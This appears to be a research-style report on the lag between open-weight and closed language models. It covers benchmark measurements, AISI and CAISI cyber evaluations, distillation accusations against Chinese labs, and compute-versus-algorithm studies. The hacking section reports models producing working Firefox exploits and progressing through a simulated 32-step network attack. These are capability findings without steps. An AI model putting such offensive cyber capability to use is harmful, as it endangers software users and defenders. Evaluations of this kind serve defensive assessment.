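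These results are compatible. Raschka's method shows only that o1-preview was at least as good as R1, not how much better it was. An open model needs only to beat the closed models released before o1-preview to get a lag of 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues require it to reach o1's level, so they find a longer lag.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Counting from December 2024, when OpenAI released the full o1, would reduce it from 8.5 months to 5.3. Statistical tolerance matters as well. In the ECI scores from October 2025, the updated R1 has 139.6 points and o1 has 140.6. By a strict rule, even the updated R1 had not caught up, but the one-point difference is probably within the margin that Epoch AI allows.

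The comparison on 17 benchmarks also gives a lag of 4.3 months for R1, but in this case because R1 passed several of the same marks as o1-preview. The marks are five points apart, so models scoring 61% and 64% both pass the 60% mark, and R1 could pass the same marks as o1-preview even if it was slightly worse.

### Whether the lag is growing

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, because developers eventually master any fixed set of tests. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model.

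| Era | First closed model | First open model to match it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17 months from its March 2023 launch to developers |
| Reasoning | o1 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves in each era. But the trend has only three points, and the last depends on the choice of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to match it. Cloutier and colleagues start the last era with Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable model for agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, but they timed the catch-up by benchmark scores.

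Closed models also came out more often. The leading developers released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, or about 2.2 and 2.9 release intervals. Open models therefore caught up sooner in the agent era, but the leaders released at least as many new models in the meantime as they had in the reasoning era.

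Other measurements disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each open model that beat all earlier open ones with the first closed model that had the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the comparison on 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

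DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, when closed developers already had reasoning models. Less than four weeks later it released R1, a reasoning model that came soon after the closed ones. The measured lag is therefore likely to shrink over time if the trend starts with V3 and grow if it starts with R1. It also depends on the benchmark, and the Intelligence Index gives V3 a much longer lag than Cloutier and colleagues' tests would. On those tests, V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before V3.

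### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka's figures for other major releases are mostly between two and six months. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

The shortest lag Raschka gives is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot first offered the model through its own service on 23 October. Measured from that launch, the lag would be 52 days.

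By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model coming out. A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day it is released. If a model starts 64 days behind and remains the best open model for 100 days, its lag over that period averages 114 days. This is one reason Epoch AI's daily averages tend to be longer than figures for individual releases.

The capability gap can change much faster. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Artificial Analysis expected the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. In late October, Kimi had 55 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. By early December, the gap between Kimi and the best closed models was back to 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*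 (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which had reached a level that Claude Fable 5 had shown 177 days earlier. By this measure, American open-weight models were about three months behind Chinese ones.

### Hacking ability

Governments pay special attention to open models' hacking abilities, because a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model or monitor its users after publishing the weights. The lag behind closed models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates this lag at four to seven months. In earlier internal tests, the institute found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

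AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

The lag was longer when a model had to carry out a whole attack. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It is also unclear from the result whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep working towards a distant goal.

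AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 had made some of the largest advances in hacking the institute had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is an early test of an open model after those advances. It includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

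Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for hacking dates from October 2026 and measures the lag of GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its hacking index. Epoch AI had built the index earlier by adapting the ECI method to about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write attacks. The figure is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organizations used different tests and models, so it is hard to tell whether the lag grew between July and October.

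A model that far behind can still do serious damage. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

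Several testers examined these two models, so their results show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the lag in months.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | not given | about 4 |
| CAISI, overall ability | about 8 | about 6 |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | at least 7 | just under 7 |

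DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is almost four times as long in CAISI's evaluation as on the Intelligence Index. The testers also disagree about whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro was closer on the Intelligence Index, but GLM-5.2 was closer in all the government tests that covered both.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

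### Equal scores and everyday use

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are more robust in use than open models with the same benchmark scores. According to *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings*, which summarizes part of the argument, open models have not fallen behind in any way that is easy to benchmark but are increasingly unlikely to match closed ones in every respect. A model can pass a fixed set of programming tasks and still fail more often when a user gives it vague instructions or an unusual project.

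Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around Fable, such as its programming tool Claude Code, and partly to the limits of benchmarks. So some of the closed developers' advantage may come from the software around the model, which an open-weight rival does not get by matching its benchmark scores.

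In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert also suggests that closed developers could extend this advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users. A company that only publishes weights would have less of this feedback, because it sees little of what users do with the model on their own computers.

But many customers don't need the best model. In AISI's simulated network, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Lambert expects companies to increasingly use open models for repetitive work that a cheap model can do well enough. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service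 for developers was processing in late March.

Elsewhere in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert says open models are in "perpetual catch-up". Closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks much cheaper. He therefore thinks the long-term lag depends more on economics than on ability. To keep up, developers of open models need enough revenue to pay for the next model, even though anyone can run their current one without paying them.

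## By what routes do rivals copy an advance in language models?

OpenAI disclosed little about how it made o1, its first reasoning model, yet six other developers released reasoning models within six months. The best documented of these is DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek published its method. Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement, from one another's papers and weights, from staff who changed jobs, and by training on the outputs of stronger models. Some American officials consider this last route, distillation, the main reason Chinese developers keep up, but the public evidence suggests it plays a smaller role.

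### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 and released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model reasons in a long chain of thought, written in ordinary text. OpenAI said it taught o1 to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The company's graphs showed o1's scores rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

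OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the problems used in training, the rule for rewarding answers or the amount of compute. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI said it withheld the full version partly for competitive advantage, and also because of user experience and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. But the announcement included a few complete chains of thought, in which o1 tries an approach, identifies a mistake and starts again.

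Rivals knew from the first day that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and that more compute would probably make it work better. They still had to find out which of several plausible designs to use.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek already had one important ingredient, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) that needs relatively little compute. It had published the method in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on a language model for mathematics.

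DeepSeek first applied GRPO to the base version of its V3 model, which had learned only to continue text, and called the result R1-Zero. It chose problems whose answers a program can check. The program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also had to keep its reasoning separate from its final answer, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

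For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO scores each answer against its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes every token in the right answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong answers a little less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps one lucky group of answers from altering the model too much.

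If only one of the four answers is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

The usual method at the time trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer would score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers, which saves memory and compute.

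DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write about 600,000 worked solutions. It retrained the base model on these and about 200,000 other examples, then finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the full o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against o1's 75.7%.

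DeepSeek also described its failed attempts to train a separate model to grade each step of the reasoning and to use a tree search like AlphaZero's. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or the other, so the paper saved later followers from spending some of their money on methods that hadn't worked for DeepSeek.

### Who else followed

The table lists early reasoning models from six other developers, including both the preview and the finished version of R1.

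| Released | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 |

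By these dates the rivals had models of the same kind as o1, though not always as good. Some followers also used much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses, speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many.

This quick succession fits the "four minute mile" effect, in which one success encourages others to try. But DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics before o1 appeared, and other laboratories may have had similar projects. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The main effect of o1's announcement may have been to persuade managers to put more staff and chips into work their researchers had already begun.

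Outsiders could also study the product. OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning by the token, so customers could see how much reasoning each question required. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) identified six recurring patterns, such as splitting a problem into parts and correcting earlier mistakes. This kind of study shows rivals what behavior to aim for, but not how to train a model to produce it. In this case, R1-Zero developed similar patterns without anyone listing them.

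### Papers and open weights

After DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, followers had much less to guess, though the paper left some things out. In March 2025 researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University released *DAPO*, an improved version of GRPO, with code and data. They had first tried plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and scored only 30% on the AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47% with reinforcement learning on a Qwen model of the same size. After several changes, the researchers reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. One change was to replace groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from them.

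Outsiders took less than two months to find what the R1 paper had left out. Their result also shows that reinforcement learning with checked answers can greatly improve a model that has no stronger model to imitate.

Chinese laboratories often adopt one another's published designs. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, gave the example of Z.ai adopting DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation a model needs to relate the tokens in a long text. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that this open exchange lets Chinese laboratories agree on new standards faster than American ones can. A follower can therefore draw on several competitors' research at once, including work by laboratories behind the frontier.

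### Staff who change jobs

Research staff can take an unpublished method to a rival. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers frequently take such secrets to new employers. Researchers can also share secrets without changing jobs. According to Lambert, it is accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers chat with friends after work about their models' latest technical secrets.

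In June 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, whom OpenAI had listed among o1's foundational contributors. R1 had been public for five months, so Meta could already read about one way to build a reasoning model. A researcher like Bansal could add what papers leave out, such as which experiments had failed at OpenAI and how to keep a large training run stable.

This route probably helped Chinese laboratories less than American ones. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for price differences. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. The effect of this route is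 very hard to measure, though, because nobody keeps a record of private conversations.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

A developer distils a strong language model (the teacher) by asking it many questions, keeping the good answers and training another model (the student) to produce them. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or any knowledge of how its makers trained it. Large companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the senators.

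To test how well this method could pass on R1's reasoning, DeepSeek trained open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares the resulting Qwen models with R1 on three tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, most of them easier than those on the AIME.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
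|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so the students are much smaller relative to R1 than the second column suggests. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on the AIME, so testing it on MATH alone would greatly overstate how much of R1's ability it had acquired.

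DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone gave the 47% on the AIME that *DAPO* later tried to match, while distillation gave 72.6%. For a small model, imitating a good teacher model therefore worked better than trial and error and took less computing power. But distillation requires an already trained teacher, and DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the best current models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

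### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, partly because data from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

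*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Lambert's estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table divides that estimate among the companies, assuming that the average exchange was the same length for each.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.4 to 3.6 billion |
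| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision | 31 to 82 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools | 118 to 314 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, so MiniMax could have collected many times what it needed to change a model's behaviour noticeably. CNAS argues that even a third of the total would far exceed the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. That is true, but DeepSeek's own share was under 1% of the exchanges and probably contained fewer tokens than that fine-tuning set. Anthropic counted only the use it detected on its own models, so the true figures could be higher for all three companies.

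None of the three accused labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion the year before, when it told reviewers of its R1 paper at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text from other AI models. Such text could explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, although deliberate distillation would have the same effect.

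In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

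The American government went further than the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the strategy of six Chinese developers, "not merely a supplement". The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

China's government rejected the charges. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the officials had no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It responded to the September advisory by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*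 (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they chose Chinese models but probably know little about how Chinese developers trained them. The committees also drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and conversations with American AI developers, so their conclusion is only partly independent of the earlier accusations.

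### Did distillation make R1 and Kimi K3?

The agencies' advisory is weakest on R1. It lists 12 American models from which DeepSeek allegedly took training data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they may have contributed to later versions but not to the original. The list also omits o1, the model R1 resembled most. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained R1 to imitate it. The success of *DAPO* also makes DeepSeek's account of its training more believable.

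The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. China's Ministry of Commerce cited such short intervals as a reason to doubt that distillation explains Chinese models' abilities. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim about K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

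The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3's initial training, which usually takes months, but it leaves enough time for fine-tuning at the end. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. So Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to improve K3 in the last weeks of training, while getting most of K3's ability from its own earlier work.

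### How much distillation explains

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Compared with ordinary Qwen models, the R1 students seemed to save a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. The gap suggests that distillation raises scores on some tests much more than it raises general ability. Two broader examples point to more modest savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, though distillation was only part of its training method. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

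From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that this is enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It also warns that student models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and that a leader could keep its best models for itself or selected customers.

Distillation also leaves followers with much of the work still to do. Lambert argues that it matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a model then improves through its own attempts at a task rather than by training on a teacher model's solutions. The follower has to build thousands of realistic tasks, write programs to check the results and pay for the computation. In Interconnects, Lambert calls distillation "not a panacea" and predicts that changes such as new regulation will not determine the balance between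 open and closed models.

Reinforcement learning limits what a follower gains by copying answers from the leader's model, but the follower can still use that model to help with the training. A simple program can check an arithmetic answer, while judging whether a model has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes considerable ability. CNAS explains that the follower can have the leader's model do the grading. Grading was one of the uses that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The leader's model can also write the practice tasks and remove errors from the training data.

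CNAS also reasons that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it were not worth the money. Their spending is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but weak evidence that they could not keep up without it, because a company would also pay for data that shortened its work by only a month.

A direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same model twice, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS thinks this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale, and outsiders don't have the Chinese companies' base models or data. Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation helps either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science and worse on abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming and science are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on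 skills that customers will pay for.

A Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a Qwen model. They warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

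Toner's conclusion in April 2026 fits this evidence better than the agencies' does. Toner told the Senate committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, and that they gained at least some benefit, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they follow American companies so closely. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it cannot reproduce a whole model.

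### Theft

Theft could give a rival more than distillation can, because a stolen model keeps all its abilities. Toner says the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, so stealing them would be difficult but possible.

Toner described three known cases of theft, none of which involved the weights of a leading model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

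These thefts exposed algorithms, hardware designs and data, but it isn't clear whether any of them helped a competitor release a better model. Companies have reasons not to report thefts and may not notice every one, so the public cases are weak evidence of how much rivals gain from theft.

### From open laboratories to closed ones

American companies also build on Chinese models. Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build Composer 2, its programming agent, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Thinking Machines distilled Kimi K2.5, using it to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling.

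Methods can also pass from open laboratories to closed ones. Epoch AI notes that the richest laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy poorer rivals, especially those that publish their models. A closed laboratory can read about GRPO or download R1 as easily as anyone else, and may have more computing power to apply what it learns. It can also do so without telling anyone, so outsiders see only part of what closed laboratories learn from open ones.

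## How much of a lead comes from algorithms and how much from computing power?

Extra computing power explains most of the improvement in the best language models between 2023 and early 2025, according to the most detailed study of the question. Better methods did more for small, cheap models. A lead that depends on methods ends when rivals learn them, but rivals with too few chips can stay behind even if they know everything the leader knows.

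### What explains the scores of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues studied models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. They corrected each model's score y for lucky guesses and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

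The left side, the log-odds, is zero for a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Ten times as much training compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. The period term represents shared progress and is the same for all models released in the same third of the study. The developer term captures "secret sauce" and is the same for all of a company's models.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score, and developer and time period together explain 21%. These factors leave the other 47% unexplained. Among models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the differences.

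The study's best-known finding, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, applies only to the top models. Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The table shows what contributed to the rise in score from one to the other.

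| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

By this calculation, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The remainder is negative because GPT-4.5's score was low for its compute compared with OpenAI's other models.

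Methods mattered more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally. Over the whole study, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. All of that gain came between the first and second periods, so the estimate doesn't show a steady trend.

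### From an efficiency factor to a score

Mertens and colleagues convert each developer's term into a factor M, which shows how many times as much compute a typical small developer would need for the same result:

M = 10^(developer term / 0.789)

Microsoft's factor of 60.5 implies a developer term of 0.789 × log₁₀(60.5) = 1.41. If a small developer's model scores 30% (−0.85 in log-odds), a Microsoft model with the same compute and release period should score 64% (−0.85 + 1.41 = 0.56 in log-odds). DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3, so the equivalent DeepSeek model should score 36%.

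DeepSeek's low factor is a reason not to read these numbers as a ranking of research skill. Using a stronger model as a teacher also raises a company's factor, because the study doesn't count the teacher's compute. The estimates for the leading closed developers are very imprecise. OpenAI's developer term corresponds to a factor of about 10, with a rough 95% range of 0.2 to 550 based on its standard error. That range is too wide to show whether OpenAI had a secret advantage.

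Models from the same company also differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for compute, developer and period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Errors in the compute figures may explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that even a company with good methods doesn't get the same benefit from them every time.

### How firm is the 80–90%?

The frontier result depends heavily on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The comparison therefore starts below the real frontier and exaggerates how much compute grew there. GPT-4.5's compute is an estimate because OpenAI hasn't published the figure. If it were a tenth of the estimate, compute would contribute 2.1 to the rise in log-odds instead of 2.9.

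Compute also seems to matter less among large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.467 instead of 0.789 points. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or about two thirds, and would still be the largest component.

The study left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. When they were added, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. In a second test, of difficult mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was 73–75%. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old, so the study provides little evidence about the methods that developers have worked on most since then.

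The study also counts only the compute used to train each model. Developers use much more compute for experiments to find out what works. When a company discovers an efficient method this way, some of its "secret sauce" comes from computing power.

### Both sides can copy

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that copying can't make up for a ten-fold disadvantage in compute. Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1, and both adopt a technique that triples efficiency. Their effective compute rises to 30 and 3, so the leader still has ten times as much. Copying narrows the gap only if the follower gains proportionally more than the leader.

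A ten-fold gap in compute is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research.

A follower could instead invent better methods than the leader. Scarce compute gives it a reason to try, and DeepSeek has invented several efficient techniques. But richer companies can test more ideas, and Ho notes that Google and OpenAI developed many of the biggest innovations, including modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models. Distillation does favour followers, but probably saves them less than a factor of ten.

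DeepSeek-V3 is the best example of a follower beating a richer rival that hadn't yet adopted the same methods. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek published its methods, however, so rivals could copy that advantage too.

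### Advances that work better at scale

Some advances, such as the transformer, are worth more to a developer with more chips. Suppose halving a model's avoidable errors takes 100 times as much compute with an old method and 30 times as much with a new one. Each halving then multiplies the new method's efficiency advantage by 3.3.

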